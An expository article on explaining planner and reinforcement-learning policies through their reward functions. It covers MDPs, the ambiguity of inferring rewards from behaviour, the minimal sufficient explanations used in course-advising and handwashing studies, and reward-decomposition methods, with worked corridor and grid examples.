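# Explaining planner policies in terms of their reward functions

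## How a policy follows from a reward, and why the reward alone does not reveal it

A planner is a computer program that works out what to do from a model of its surroundings, a list of available actions and a reward function, which scores what happens. It searches for the behaviour with the highest expected score. Engineers use planners to steer robots through buildings, and researchers have built others that advise students on which courses to take.

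In principle, the reward function accounts for everything a planner does, because the planner does whatever scores best. But people who know the reward function often cannot say why the planner took one action rather than another, or what it will do next. Researchers call work on this problem explainable planning. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) surveys the field and traces the need for explanations to two causes. People can compute far less than a planner can, and their model of the problem often differs from the planner's.

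The gap between reward and policy has practical consequences. People who share a corridor with a robot want to know what it will do, and those responsible for the robot also want to know whether its reward function is the right one, since a planner maximises a badly chosen reward as thoroughly as a good one.

### The parts of a Markov decision process

The standard mathematical form of the planner's problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) defines an MDP by five parts, illustrated here with a delivery robot. States are the situations the robot can be in, such as its location and remaining charge. Actions are what it can do in each state. Transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state for every state and action. For example, a left turn on a wet floor might succeed with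 probability 0.95 and end in a skid with probability 0.05. The reward function assigns a number to each state and action (a cost is a negative reward). The discount factor, written $\gamma$ and usually a little below 1, reduces the weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$. A reward ten steps away is multiplied by about 0.35 when $\gamma = 0.9$ and by about 0.90 when $\gamma = 0.99$. Tasks with a definite end can do without discounting.

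The Markov assumption is that the probability of the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the system got there. Whether this holds depends partly on what the designer includes in the state. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introductory text, uses the example of a robot that must reach a charging station without hitting walls, and one of its first questions is what exactly the robot's state is. If a corridor fills up at lunchtime and the state leaves out the time of day, the model can only average the crowded hours with the empty ones.

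A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state. The number of policies that involve no randomness is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states (Vidyasagar, 2023, *A Tutorial Introduction to Reinforcement Learning*). Two actions and four states give 16 policies, but four actions and twenty states give more than a trillion, so comparing policies one at a time is feasible only for toy problems.

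Planners get round this with Q-values. The Q-value of an action is the expected sum of (discounted) rewards from taking that action now and following a given policy afterwards. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected sum from any state. It isn't obvious that a single policy could be best from every starting point at once, but Chi and colleagues note that at least one always exists, and that it needs no randomness. Its Q-values, written $Q^*$, satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

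$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $a$ the action, $s'$ a possible next state and $P$ its probability. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted average, over all possible next states, of the value of the best action in each.

$Q^*$ appears on both sides of the equation, so the planner solves for it iteratively. It starts with any guess at the Q-values, computes the right-hand side, replaces the guess with the result, and repeats. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so at $\gamma = 0.9$, 44 rounds are enough to make it a hundred times smaller. The planner then takes the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

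The reward function is only one term in this equation. The transition probabilities describe the world, and the discount factor sets how much the future counts. Solving the equation means taking the maximum repeatedly, at every state that might follow.

### Two corridors

Suppose the robot can deliver a parcel through either of two corridors. Its reward function subtracts one point for each minute of travel and 15 points for each collision. Corridor A is short and crowded, and takes 5 minutes with 0.5 expected collisions. Corridor B takes 10 minutes with 0.1 expected collisions. Now suppose half the people stay at home and the expected collisions halve in both corridors.

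| | Cost of corridor A | Cost of corridor B | The robot takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy building | 5 + 0.5 × 15 = 12.5 | 10 + 0.1 × 15 = 11.5 | B |
| Quiet building | 5 + 0.25 × 15 = 8.75 | 10 + 0.05 × 15 = 10.75 | A |

The robot has changed its route even though the reward function is the same. The costs in the table are Q-values with the sign reversed, and the Bellman equation uses these Q-values to compute the values of earlier decisions. In the busy building, one minute before the junction, the value of driving on is −1 for that minute plus −11.5, the better of the two Q-values at the junction (−12.5 and −11.5), for a total of −12.5.

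A person can know the whole reward function, including the exact penalty for a collision, and still not know which way the robot will turn. Predicting the turn also requires four numbers from the world model, two travel times and two collision rates, and the arithmetic to combine them with the reward. The arithmetic is trivial here, but it rarely is. Vidyasagar gives the example of chess, where the rules are fully known and the result of a game is easy to score, but there are so many possible continuations that nobody can work out the exact prospects of most positions.

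Planners face the same limit and take shortcuts, which can change what they do. Suppose that all of corridor A's collisions happen at the doorway at its far end, that corridor B's are spread evenly along its length, and that the planner adds up costs only four minutes ahead. It counts 4 points for A and 4.6 for B, so it sends the robot down A in the busy building, even though its reward function is the same and its model of the world is accurate.

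Chakraborti and colleagues use "inference reconciliation" for helping a person follow a calculation that is too long for them, and "model reconciliation" for correcting the person's picture of the problem. Stating the reward function alone does neither, unless the reward is the only thing the person had wrong.

### From behaviour back to the reward

The inference also fails in the other direction, because someone who watches the robot for a while cannot tell from its behaviour alone which reward it is maximising. Machine-learning researchers call the problem of inferring a reward from behaviour inverse reinforcement learning, and they have known about this ambiguity since work on the problem began.

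In the busy building, the two corridors are equally good when the penalty for a collision is 12.5 minutes. If the penalty is higher, the robot takes B. An observer who has watched a hundred trips down B can therefore conclude that the penalty is at least 12.5 minutes, but not whether it is 15 minutes or 15,000.

The overall size of the rewards is out of reach too. Multiply every reward by the same positive number and every total grows by the same factor, so the ranking stays as it was. If the robot's designer counts in seconds, charging 60 points a minute and 900 a collision, the totals become 750 and 690 and the robot still takes B. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call this positive linear scaling, and it is one member of a much larger family. They prove that an optimal policy fixes the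 reward only up to what they call optimality-preserving transformations, which are all the changes that leave the same actions best in every state. (Reward shaping, a way of moving reward from one step to another, is among them.)

Even a reward of zero everywhere fits this behavior, as *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) notes. If no action is rewarded or penalized, all routes are equally good, so taking B every day is optimal. Skalse and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the agent takes every optimal action at least some of the time. Under that assumption, if the robot never takes A, A must be worse than B.

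However, adding a constant to the reward can change the policy. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of models of how people choose routes and activities, warns that this is safe only when the length of the episode is fixed or otherwise controlled. In the corridor example, adding one point for every minute of travel cancels the time penalty, and the longer route gains more points than the shorter one. In the quiet building, the total penalty is then 3.75 for corridor A and 0.75 for corridor B, so the robot switches from A to B.

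More data of the same kind does not help identify the reward. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) argues that if two reward functions lead to the same policy and the same distribution of trips, the records look the same under both, so no method that uses only those records can separate them. Observing the robot in a different setting can narrow the possibilities. An observer who also sees the robot take A in the quiet building learns that the penalty for a collision is at most 25 minutes, because with a higher penalty the robot would have stayed with B. The penalty must then be between 12.5 and 25 minutes.

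An observer can learn more about the reward from a robot that makes mistakes. Suppose the robot follows a Boltzmann rule, a common model of noisy choice in which the odds of an action rise exponentially with its value. With the noise parameter at 1, the robot takes B on about 73% of its trips through the busy building. An observer who knows that parameter, and knows that the penalty for each minute is one point, can infer from the 73% that the corridors differ by exactly one point, and then that the penalty being inferred is 15. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in general, such a noisy policy leaves less ambiguity about the reward than an optimal one does. However, the observer has to know how noisy the robot is, because halving all the rewards and making the choices twice as sensitive to them produces identical behaviour.

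Skalse and Abate (2024) raise this second difficulty in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Inferring a reward from behaviour requires a model of how the reward produced the behaviour, and that model is almost always wrong somewhere. They have human behaviour in mind, but an observer of a robot can make the same sort of error about the robot's world. In the quiet building, a robot with a collision penalty of 30 minutes gets totals of 12.5 and 11.5, the same as a robot with a penalty of 15 minutes in the busy building. An observer who misjudges how crowded the robot assumes the building is will therefore get the collision penalty wrong by a factor of two without noticing.

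The error may become apparent only when conditions change. With a penalty of either 15 or 30, the robot takes corridor B in the busy building. In the quiet building, it takes A if the penalty is 15 and B if it is 30. Skalse and colleagues prove a result for the extreme case. If a new environment has different transition probabilities from the old one, a reward that fitted the old behaviour can take essentially any value in the new one. Their result assumes that the reward can vary with the state an action leads to, which many formulations do not allow, but the corridor example does not need this assumption.

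### Four things that "understanding" can mean

Someone who claims to understand the robot might be claiming any of several abilities, and a person can have one without the others.

The most modest goal is to explain why the robot took an action. "It took B because B had the lower expected cost" is correct but almost uninformative, since the same explanation fits every choice an optimal planner makes, and an answer that mentions the collisions is better.

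Comparing the action with a particular alternative requires more. Explainable-planning researchers call "why B rather than A?" a contrastive question and the rejected option, A, the foil. Chakraborti and colleagues treat even a plain "why?" as contrastive, with all other plans as the implicit foil. Naming one foil makes the answer much shorter, because it can leave out whatever the two options share. Corridor B takes 5 minutes longer than A but avoids 0.4 collisions, which are worth 6 minutes, so B is better by 1 minute. This comparison doesn't show whether B is better than a third corridor.

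In a prediction test, people say what the system will do before they see it act. Someone who has watched the robot for a month can pass such a test in the busy building by answering "B" each time, without knowing about its reward function, but will then fail on the first quiet day. Someone who knows the reward can get the quiet day right by redoing the comparison above, provided they also know that the collisions have halved. A test that uses only familiar situations can't distinguish these two people.

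An auditor must judge whether 15 minutes is the right penalty for a collision. The behaviour in the busy building doesn't help, because a penalty of 1,000 would produce the same trips. Accurate prediction is therefore not enough for an audit. Nor is it strictly necessary, since a hospital manager could read the figure 15, think of patients on crutches, and object without working out a single route. More often, presumably, such a number looks reasonable until somebody sees what it leads to, and in those cases the manager does need predictions.

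How much ambiguity about the reward a person can tolerate depends on which of these they are trying to do. Skalse and colleagues make a similar point about algorithms, for which ambiguity is harmless as long as every reward that fits the data gives the same result in the intended use. Predicting the robot in the busy building requires knowing only that the penalty is above 12.5. Predicting it in the quiet building requires knowing whether the penalty is above or below 25, and an audit requires its actual value. Skalse and Abate likewise distinguish imitating an agent, which may work well even with a wrong reward, from finding out what the agent is trying to achieve, which requires the right one.

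What needs explaining depends on the person as well as the task. Chakraborti and colleagues distinguish the planner's end user from the designer who supplies its domain model and the programmer who writes its search algorithm. An end user mostly wants to know why the robot is coming this way. The audit seems to fall mainly to the domain designer, or to whoever has to approve the designer's work.

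### Computing a policy and training one

The robot in the corridors computes its policy from a stated reward function, but many systems get their policies in other ways. In reinforcement learning, as Vidyasagar defines it, the transition probabilities and rewards of the MDP are fixed but unknown to the learner, which has to find a good policy by trying actions and observing the results.

Q-learning, a widely used method, uses the reward to update its estimates of the Q-values. After every action, the program moves the estimate for that action a little towards the reward it just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. This update is based on the Bellman equation, but it uses the one next state that occurred instead of averaging over all possible ones. Once training ends, the program chooses actions using the stored estimates, or a neural network that approximates them,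 and no longer uses the reward function.

A planner uses the 15-minute penalty for a collision to calculate its action, whereas for a trained policy the penalty is part of how it was trained. The training may have stopped short of the optimum, and the policy may even have come to pursue a goal that differs from the training reward. An explanation in terms of the reward can therefore be true of the planner but false of the trained policy, even if the two have behaved identically on every trip so far.

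The model-based approach that Chi and colleagues describe is an intermediate case. A program first estimates the transition probabilities by counting how often each next state followed each action, then plans with those estimates. The program does plan from the stated reward, but its world model is only as accurate as its sample. If a robot collected its counts in the busy months, it would keep taking corridor B in the quiet ones, and a person who fully knew the reward and had an accurate view of the building would wrongly predict A.

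Much of the recent literature is about trained policies. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and sorts them by whether they try to explain the whole policy, one stretch of behaviour, or a single action in a given situation. The same division applies to planners. Explaining one action can answer "why B rather than A?", but a person who has to predict what the robot will do in a building where they haven't seen it operate needs something closer to an explanation of the whole policy.

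### Explaining decision-theoretic advice

Attempts to put this kind of arithmetic into words go back at least to the 1980s and to decision theory, the study of choice by expected value or "utility". Langlotz, Shortliffe and Fagan (1988), in *A Methodology for Generating Computer-based Explanations of Decision-theoretic Advice*, wanted physicians to accept advice from decision trees, which are diagrams of options and their possible outcomes. Their program compared the branches of a tree, looked for the differences in structure or in matching variables that made one branch score higher, and described the most significant in English sentences without formulas, probabilities or utilities. Klein's thesis proposal, *Explaining and Refining Decision-Theoretic Choices* (1987), gives the example of a system that advises a computer operator to copy a large dataset to tape and justifies the advice by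 printing its value function: 0.2 times a score for operator time, plus 0.4 times one for turnaround time, and so on through user time and material cost. Klein finds this a poor explanation, even though it includes every number, because it lists all the factors when one or two probably decided the matter, puts them in an order that means nothing to the operator, and omits the conditions under which those weights apply. Klein and Shortliffe (1994), in *A framework for explaining decision-theoretic advice*, developed a quantitative way of choosing what to mention. Carenini and Moore (1999), in *Tailoring Evaluative Arguments to User's Preferences*, adapted it for arguments about which house to buy. They describe its two main ideas as a measure of how "compelling" each objective is and a test that keeps only the objectives that stand out from the rest on that measure. In their version, the measure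 depends on how far an objective lifts an option above the worst case or holds it below the best. The value functions in Klein's proposal score a set of options at a single point of choice, whereas the score of an action in an MDP also includes the actions that will follow it, so an explainer has to decide which parts of the future to mention.

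## A course-advising planner that justifies its recommendations

In *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, Khan, Poupart and Black (2009) chose which future outcomes to include in an explanation by computing how much each one contributes to an action's value. Their main test case was a planner that recommends elective courses to computer science students at the University of Waterloo. When a student asks why the planner chose a particular pair of courses, a program lists the smallest set of likely outcomes needed to prove that no other pair scores higher.

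In the planner's model, a student takes two electives in each of the last three terms. There are seven electives, which makes 21 possible pairs. The state includes the student's grades, the subject areas they have covered and the number of terms left, and there are 117.4 million possible states. Khan and colleagues estimated the transition probabilities from the records of 14,000 students.

The reward function has two components, one for passing six electives and one for covering three subject areas. Both rewards come at the end of the third term, without discounting. Khan, Poupart and Black point out in an earlier paper on the planner, *Explaining Recommendations Generated by MDPs*, that failing a course carries no separate penalty. But the student has room for exactly six electives, so a single failure makes six passes impossible.

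### Counting visits to states

The value of a policy is usually written as a sum of rewards over time. Khan and colleagues add up the same rewards state by state. The occupancy frequency of a state, written $\lambda$, is the expected number of times that a system following the policy will visit it, where a visit $t$ steps away counts as only $\gamma^t$ of a visit. For a policy $\pi$ and a starting state $s_0$, the frequencies satisfy

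$$\lambda(s') = \delta(s', s_0) + \gamma \sum_{s} P(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\, \lambda(s)$$

where $\delta$ is 1 if $s'$ is the starting state and 0 otherwise. The system visits a state either by starting there or by arriving from a state it has already visited, and the two terms on the right count these two cases. Every visit earns the state's reward, so the value of the policy is

$$V^\pi(s_0) = \sum_{s} \lambda(s)\, r(s, \pi(s))$$

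Suppose a state gives a reward of 10 points, and the system is in that state now and has an even chance of returning in two steps. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the state's discounted frequency is 1 + 0.5 × 0.81 = 1.405, so it contributes 14.05 points. Adding the discounted rewards step by step gives the same total, with 10 points now and an expected 4.05 two steps later.

The same sum gives an action's Q-value when the program uses the frequencies that result from taking that action first.

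A sum with 117.4 million terms is useless as an explanation, so the program groups states into scenarios. A scenario is a set of states that share the values of some variables, such as all the final states in which the student has passed six electives. The sum then needs only one term for each value of each reward component. For course advising, it has four terms, two for whether the student has passed six electives and two for whether the student has covered three areas.

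### Three sentence templates

The program turns a term into English by filling in a template. The basic sentence is that the action "is likely to take you to" a scenario about so many times. What the program adds depends on how the recommended action compares with the others:

- If its frequency is the highest by a wide margin (Khan and colleagues used twice the next highest), the program calls it the only action likely to lead there and adds that the figure is higher than for any other action.
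- If its frequency is the highest by less than that, the program adds that the figure is as high as for any other action.
- If neither applies, the program gives the frequency without a comparison.

The first two templates also have lowest-frequency versions for scenarios to avoid. In one example, the program justifies taking CS343 and CS448 because they lead to six completed courses by the final term "about 0.86 times", and no other action gives a higher frequency. The student cannot tell whether the next-best pair would give 0.85 or 0.45. The figure also assumes that the student follows the planner's advice in all later terms, which the explanation doesn't mention.

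Discounting makes the frequencies in these explanations harder to interpret. Khan and colleagues also explained a planner that prompts people with dementia through the steps of washing their hands, with the explanations written for a caregiver who can judge whether a prompt makes sense. When the planner recommends doing nothing, one of the stated reasons is that this leads to a state with no prompt "about 12.71 times". The planner looks 100 steps ahead with a discount factor of 0.95, so even a state occupied at every step would have a frequency of only about 20. A caregiver who reads 12.71 as an ordinary count will underestimate how often the system stays silent. Khan and colleagues accept that users may need to be told about the discount factor.

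### The minimal sufficient explanation

A single sentence from these templates may not prove that the recommended action is optimal. A pair of courses can have the best chance of covering three areas and still be a worse choice overall because it makes six passes unlikely. Khan and colleagues therefore look for a minimal sufficient explanation (MSE), the smallest set of terms that proves the action optimal without the other terms.

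The program tests whether a set of terms $E$ is sufficient by giving it a value:

$$V_E = \sum_{i \in E} \lambda_i r_i + \sum_{j \notin E} \lambda_j r_{\min}$$

The program counts each term in the explanation in full. For each omitted term, it keeps the frequency but replaces the reward with the lowest value that the reward component can take. The set of terms is sufficient if the resulting total, $V_E$, is still higher than the Q-value of every other action.

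Khan, Poupart and Black, in *Automated Explanations for MDP Policies*, describe the search in terms of each term's gain, $\lambda_i (r_i - r_{\min})$, which is how much $V_E$ rises when the explanation includes that term. The program works as follows:

1. Find the scenario for each value of each reward component, and compute its occupancy frequency under the recommended action.
2. Compute the gain of each term and sort the terms from largest to smallest.
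3. Add terms in that order until $V_E$ exceeds the Q-value of the second-best action.
4. Turn each chosen term into a sentence with one of the templates.

Each term adds its own gain regardless of which others are present, so taking the largest first reaches the threshold with the fewest terms.

Suppose the recommended action has terms of 8.6, 4.0 and 1.4, for a total of 14.0. The second-best action is worth 11, and the minimum reward is 0. The first term alone gives 8.6, which is less than 11. The first two give 12.6, which is more than 11, so the program leaves out the third. If the second-best action were worth 13, the explanation would need all three.

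The worst-case assumption matters when rewards can be negative. Suppose the 1.4 comes from a scenario that the system is certain to reach once, and that this reward component could have been as low as −2. If the program leaves the term out, it has to count it as −2, so the first two terms guarantee a total of only 12.6 − 2 = 10.6. This is less than 11, so the program has to include the third term.

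Students can't check this proof because the sentences they read don't include the rewards or the Q-value of the second-best action. Poupart, Khan and Black (2010), in *Explaining Automated Policies for Sequential Decision Making*, left out numerical utilities because people find them harder to grasp than frequencies. The explanation is therefore sufficient only for someone who already has the reward function and that Q-value, such as the planner's designer.

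Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, leaves the MSE unchanged. Adding a constant is safe here because the number of steps is fixed. So if the explanation changes after the designer edits the model, the edit did more than rescale or shift the rewards.

### How many reasons the planners needed

Khan and colleagues computed explanations for 182 states in course advising and 382 randomly generated states in handwashing. They also recorded how close the second-best action came to the best one.

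| Terms in the MSE | Course advising: states | Second-best value ÷ best value (mean) | Handwashing: states | Second-best value ÷ best value (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 134 | 0.46 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 48 | 0.81 | 142 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0 | – | 94 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0 | – | 119 | 0.68 |
| 5 | – | – | 2 | 0.61 |
| 6 | – | – | 25 | 0.69 |

Close decisions generally needed more terms. The exception, at five terms, rests on only two states.

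Explanations for course advising never needed more than two of the four terms, but this was guaranteed. The other two terms are for missing a requirement, which earns the minimum reward, so their gain is always zero. The handwashing result is more impressive. That planner has 19 terms, only three of which have zero gain for the same reason, and its explanations never needed more than six.

### What 37 students made of the explanations

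Khan and colleagues showed 37 computer science students five recommendations each, three with explanations from the program and two with explanations from human advisers. The wording the students read was friendlier than that of the raw templates. In an example from Poupart and colleagues' talk, a pair of courses gives "about 79% chance" of completing six electives by the end of the final term.

The students gave 111 responses to the program's explanations. In 65 of them (59%), the student could understand the explanation without any other information. In 77 (69%), the student wanted more information, so both were true in at least 31 responses. Students judged the explanation accurate in 84 responses, and in 79 they found that it gave extra information that helped them decide.

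Students wanted the planner to consider their interests, their career plans and the difficulty of the courses, most of which its model left out. The advisers who reviewed the explanations raised much the same points. Explanations that mention only degree requirements presumably make these omissions easy to notice, which is useful for an audit. But the study didn't ask students what they thought the planner's objective was.

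Students initially disagreed with the recommendation in 26 responses, and in 9 of these the explanation changed their minds. Most of the other 17 disagreements came from factors the model did not include, so no explanation of the existing model could have resolved those disagreements.

It is hard to tell whether the nine reversals were good decisions. The recommendations were optimal according to a model that ignored career plans, so a student with a sound private reason for choosing other courses may have been wrong to accept them. To find out whether persuasion was warranted, the researchers would have needed to include some bad recommendations and check whether students still rejected them. They also didn't run a prediction test, such as asking what the planner would recommend to the same student after a failed course.

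Of the 37 students, 24 found the human advisers' explanations easier to understand than the program's. When asked what was most convincing, 21 chose the advisers and the program together, 12 the advisers alone, and 4 the program alone.

*Policy Explanation and Model Refinement in Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Khan, 2013) distinguishes explanations that help people check a model from those that win acceptance. An explainer that only had to win acceptance could add irrelevant information, or compare the recommendation with extreme alternatives to make it look good. Khan intended the MSE mainly for checking the model, but it can only prove that an action is best given the transition probabilities and rewards. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that it can't justify those inputs.

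Dodson, Mattei and Goldsmith aimed more openly at persuasion in *A Natural Language Argumentation Interface for Explanation Generation in Markov Decision Processes*. Their course-advising system at the University of Kentucky selects the true statements that students are likely to find most convincing, and replaces probabilities with phrases such as "very likely". They set aside the question of whether the model is correct. According to Khan, a later user study by the same group found that people accepted these explanations more readily than MSEs.

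### One relevant variable for power-plant operators

An MSE describes what an action will probably lead to. Elizalde, Sucar and colleagues, in *Integrating Probabilistic and Knowledge-Based Systems for Explanation Generation*, instead explain an action by one feature of the present situation, the "relevant variable". They train power-plant operators on a simulator to handle emergencies such as an unstable water level in the steam drum. One explanation, written by an expert, is that the operator should close the feed-water valve because the plant is not generating power.

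To find the relevant variable automatically, their program runs each variable through its possible values while holding the others fixed, and records how much the value of the state changes. If that value ranges from 20 to 90 as the level of generation changes, but only from 35 to 60 as the drum pressure changes, the program picks generation. If two variables tie, it picks the one that changes the optimal action more often. This method chose the same variable as the expert in all ten cases they tried. *Policy Explanation in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Elizalde, Sucar and colleagues, 2008) reports strong general agreement with the expert in a further comparison on 30 states, where the rule based on value seemed to work better than the one based on changes of action.

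However, the value-based calculation doesn't refer to the recommended action. A variable can greatly affect how well the plant will do without changing which valve the operator should turn. Khan objects that the method doesn't mirror the planner's reasoning, so it may not help anyone debug the planner.

Elizalde and colleagues did test what people could do after reading explanations. Ten people with varying experience of power plants trained on the simulator in two groups. Both groups received the suggested actions and were alerted to their errors, but only one received explanations. When they later handled similar situations without help, the group that had read explanations did significantly better. This is stronger evidence of understanding than a rating, though from a very small sample. The explanations came from the expert, so the result doesn't show that automatically generated ones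 would work as well.

### "Why not the courses I wanted?"

Throughout the Waterloo study, students asked to compare the recommended courses with others, especially when they preferred a different pair. Khan and colleagues extended the program to answer these contrastive questions. The program takes the MSE for the recommended pair and fills in the same templates for the student's choice.

An example from Poupart and colleagues shows a weakness of this approach. Each of the two degree requirements is worth 100 points:

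| | Chance of passing six electives | Chance of covering three areas | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended action | 0.67 | 0.95 | 162 |
| Second-best action | 0.25 | 0.68 | 93 |

The term for covering three areas is worth 95 points, which exceeds 93, so it makes up the whole MSE. A student who prefers the second-best action will read that it has a 68% chance of covering the areas, compared with 95% for the recommended one. But this accounts for only 27 of the 69 points between the two actions. The other 42 come from the chance of passing six electives, which the explanation omits. The MSE selects the largest contributions to the recommended action's value, but the student wanted to know how the two actions differ. The minimal sufficient explanation introduced in 2019 (MSX) selects its reasons from those differences.

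## Splitting an agent's values by type of reward

A reinforcement-learning program normally receives its reward as a single number at each step, even when the designer computed that number by adding up several others. Erwig, Fern and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*, gave the program the separate numbers, and it learned a Q-value for each type of reward. They explained a choice between two actions by listing how the actions' Q-values differ for each type. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, changed how the program learns these values and added the reasons against the chosen action to the explanation. One of their examples is an agent for the video game Dota 2, whose reward is already a sum of more than ten quantities, including kills, deaths and net worth.

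Erwig and colleagues wrote for programmers who leave some choices in a program open and use reinforcement learning to make them. In their test case, an agent has up to 100 steps to collect fruit on a grid. Lightning strikes at random, more often in some places than in others, and a strike ends the game. There are nine reward types, one for each of eight fruits and one for lightning. In one position the agent moves right, and a single Q-value for that move doesn't show whether the agent is heading for a particular fruit or avoiding lightning. Separate Q-values for each reward type show that moving right is better than moving up by a total of 0.22 on three of the fruits, and worse by a total of 0.20 on four other reward types.

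### Why the values add up

Suppose the reward is a sum of components, $R = \sum_c R_c$. The component Q-value $Q_c^\pi(s,a)$ is the Q-value of action $a$ under policy $\pi$ when only rewards of type $c$ count. Since the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values,

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = E\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \sum_c R_c(s_t,a_t)\right] = \sum_c E\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R_c(s_t,a_t)\right] = \sum_c Q_c^\pi(s,a)$$

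MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, prove the same result for weighted components. They point out that the result is less restrictive than it looks because, although the total has to be a sum, each component can be any function of the state and action.

For the delivery robot in the busy building, the component values in corridor B are −10 for time and −1.5 for collisions, and in corridor A they are −5 for time and −7.5 for collisions.

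The equation holds only if every component value describes the same policy. The best possible value is −5 for time, through corridor A, and −1.5 for collisions, through corridor B. These add up to −6.5, which the robot can't achieve because it can't take both corridors. A program that learns the best value of each component separately and adds them up makes this mistake.

### Three rules for learning the components

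Juozapaitis and colleagues compare three learning rules. All of them update each component in the manner of Q-learning:

$$Q_c(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_c(s,a) + \alpha\left[r_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s',a')\right]$$

Here $r_c$ is the reward of type $c$ the agent has just received, $s'$ is the state it has reached, and $\alpha$ sets how far each update moves the estimate. The rules differ only in $a'$, the agent's assumed next action.

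Imagine a fork in a path. The left branch leads to gold worth 10 points and the right branch to treasure worth 15, and either one ends the episode. There is no discounting, and during training the agent explores by taking the worse branch 10% of the time. The three rules give these values for reaching the fork:

| Rule | Next action $a'$ in the update | Gold | Treasure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
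| HRA | The best action for that component alone | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| drSARSA | The action the agent actually takes next | 1 | 13.5 | 14.5 |
| drQ | The action with the highest total | 0 | 15 | 15 |

HRA (Hybrid Reward Architecture) calculates its gold value for a policy of always going left and its treasure value for a policy of always going right, so no single policy earns the total of 25. If the agent could get a guaranteed 20 points somewhere else, it would still choose the fork and collect only 15. Juozapaitis and colleagues note that the resulting policy can be arbitrarily bad, however long the agent trains.

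*Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) introduced HRA to speed up learning, since the value of one fruit depends on much less of the state than the value of all of them. The researchers knew that the total was generally not the optimal value. HRA learned a fruit-collecting task faster than a standard method with the same neural network, and it scored above human level at the video game Ms. Pac-Man. They also tried learning each component's value under a policy of random moves. Those values do add up to the value of the full reward, because they all describe the same policy, but an explanation based on them would be about an agent that moves at random.

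Under drSARSA, the components add up and describe a policy that the agent follows only during training. Afterwards the agent normally stops exploring, so the 1 point for gold at the fork refers to gold that it will never collect. Reducing exploration doesn't solve the problem, because explaining "why right rather than left?" requires an accurate value for going left, and the program can only learn that by going left often enough.

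Decomposed reward Q-learning (drQ) first finds the action with the highest total value and then uses that action to update every component. Juozapaitis and colleagues took the rule from earlier work on teams of cooperating agents. They proved that each component converges to its value under the optimal policy if the program keeps trying every action in every state and $\alpha$ shrinks at a suitable rate.

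The usual proof that Q-learning converges relies on every update shrinking the error by a fixed factor. This property doesn't hold for drQ's components early in training, because the choice of $a'$ depends on the other components, whose values are still wrong. But the sums of the components behave exactly like the Q-values in ordinary Q-learning. Once these sums are accurate enough, the best action in each state stops changing, and each component's updates then estimate the value of a fixed policy.

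When two actions tie for best, there is more than one optimal policy, and the components can differ between them. With a collision penalty of 12.5 minutes, both corridors in the busy building total 11.25 minutes, but corridor A's total is 5 for time and 6.25 for collisions, while corridor B's is 10 for time and 1.25 for collisions. Both splits are correct for a robot about to reach the junction.

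The proof covers programs that store a separate value for every state and action. Juozapaitis and colleagues also built neural-network versions of the three rules for larger problems, which they support with experiments but not a proof. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021) describes a later neural-network method, RD², that also updates all components using the action with the highest total.

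### Reward differences and the reasons that suffice

The reward difference explanation (RDX) for preferring action $a_1$ to action $a_2$ is the list of differences between their component values:

$$\Delta_c(s,a_1,a_2) = Q_c(s,a_1) - Q_c(s,a_2)$$

Juozapaitis and colleagues draw the RDX as a bar chart with one bar for each component. Bars above zero show reasons for $a_1$, and bars below zero show reasons for $a_2$. When corridor B is compared with corridor A in the busy building, the bars are −5 for time and +6 for collisions. For the Waterloo planner's recommended courses, both bars would be positive, and the RDX would include the 42 points that the MSE left out.

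With ten or more components, an RDX can be too much to take in. The MSX picks out a few bars that are enough to settle the comparison. Suppose an agent on a grid goes east instead of north, and the differences are:

| Treasure | Cliff | Fuel | Gold | Monster | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +4 | +3 | +1 | −5 | −1 | +2 |

1. Add up the sizes of the negative bars. This is the disadvantage, $d = 5 + 1 = 6$.
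2. Take positive bars from the largest down until their sum exceeds $d$. Treasure gives 4, which is too little, and treasure and cliff give 7. These two form the positive half of the explanation, MSX⁺.
3. Subtract the smallest bar in MSX⁺ from its sum. This is the just-insufficient advantage, $v = 7 - 3 = 4$.
4. Take negative bars from the largest down until their sizes add up to more than $v$. Gold alone gives 5, so gold is the negative half, MSX⁻.

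MSX⁺ is the smallest set $M$ of components with $\sum_{c \in M} \Delta_c > d$, and MSX⁻ is the smallest set with $\sum_{c \in M} -\Delta_c > v$.

The explanation is then that going east is better for treasure and for avoiding the cliff, but worse for gold. Including the disadvantage in gold shows why both advantages are necessary, since neither the 4 points for treasure nor the 3 points for avoiding the cliff would outweigh it alone.

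A reader who sees only these three bars can't quite verify the conclusion. The bars add up to 7 − 5 = 2 in favour of going east, but the reader has to trust that the hidden disadvantages total less than 2. Showing $d$ next to the bars would fix this.

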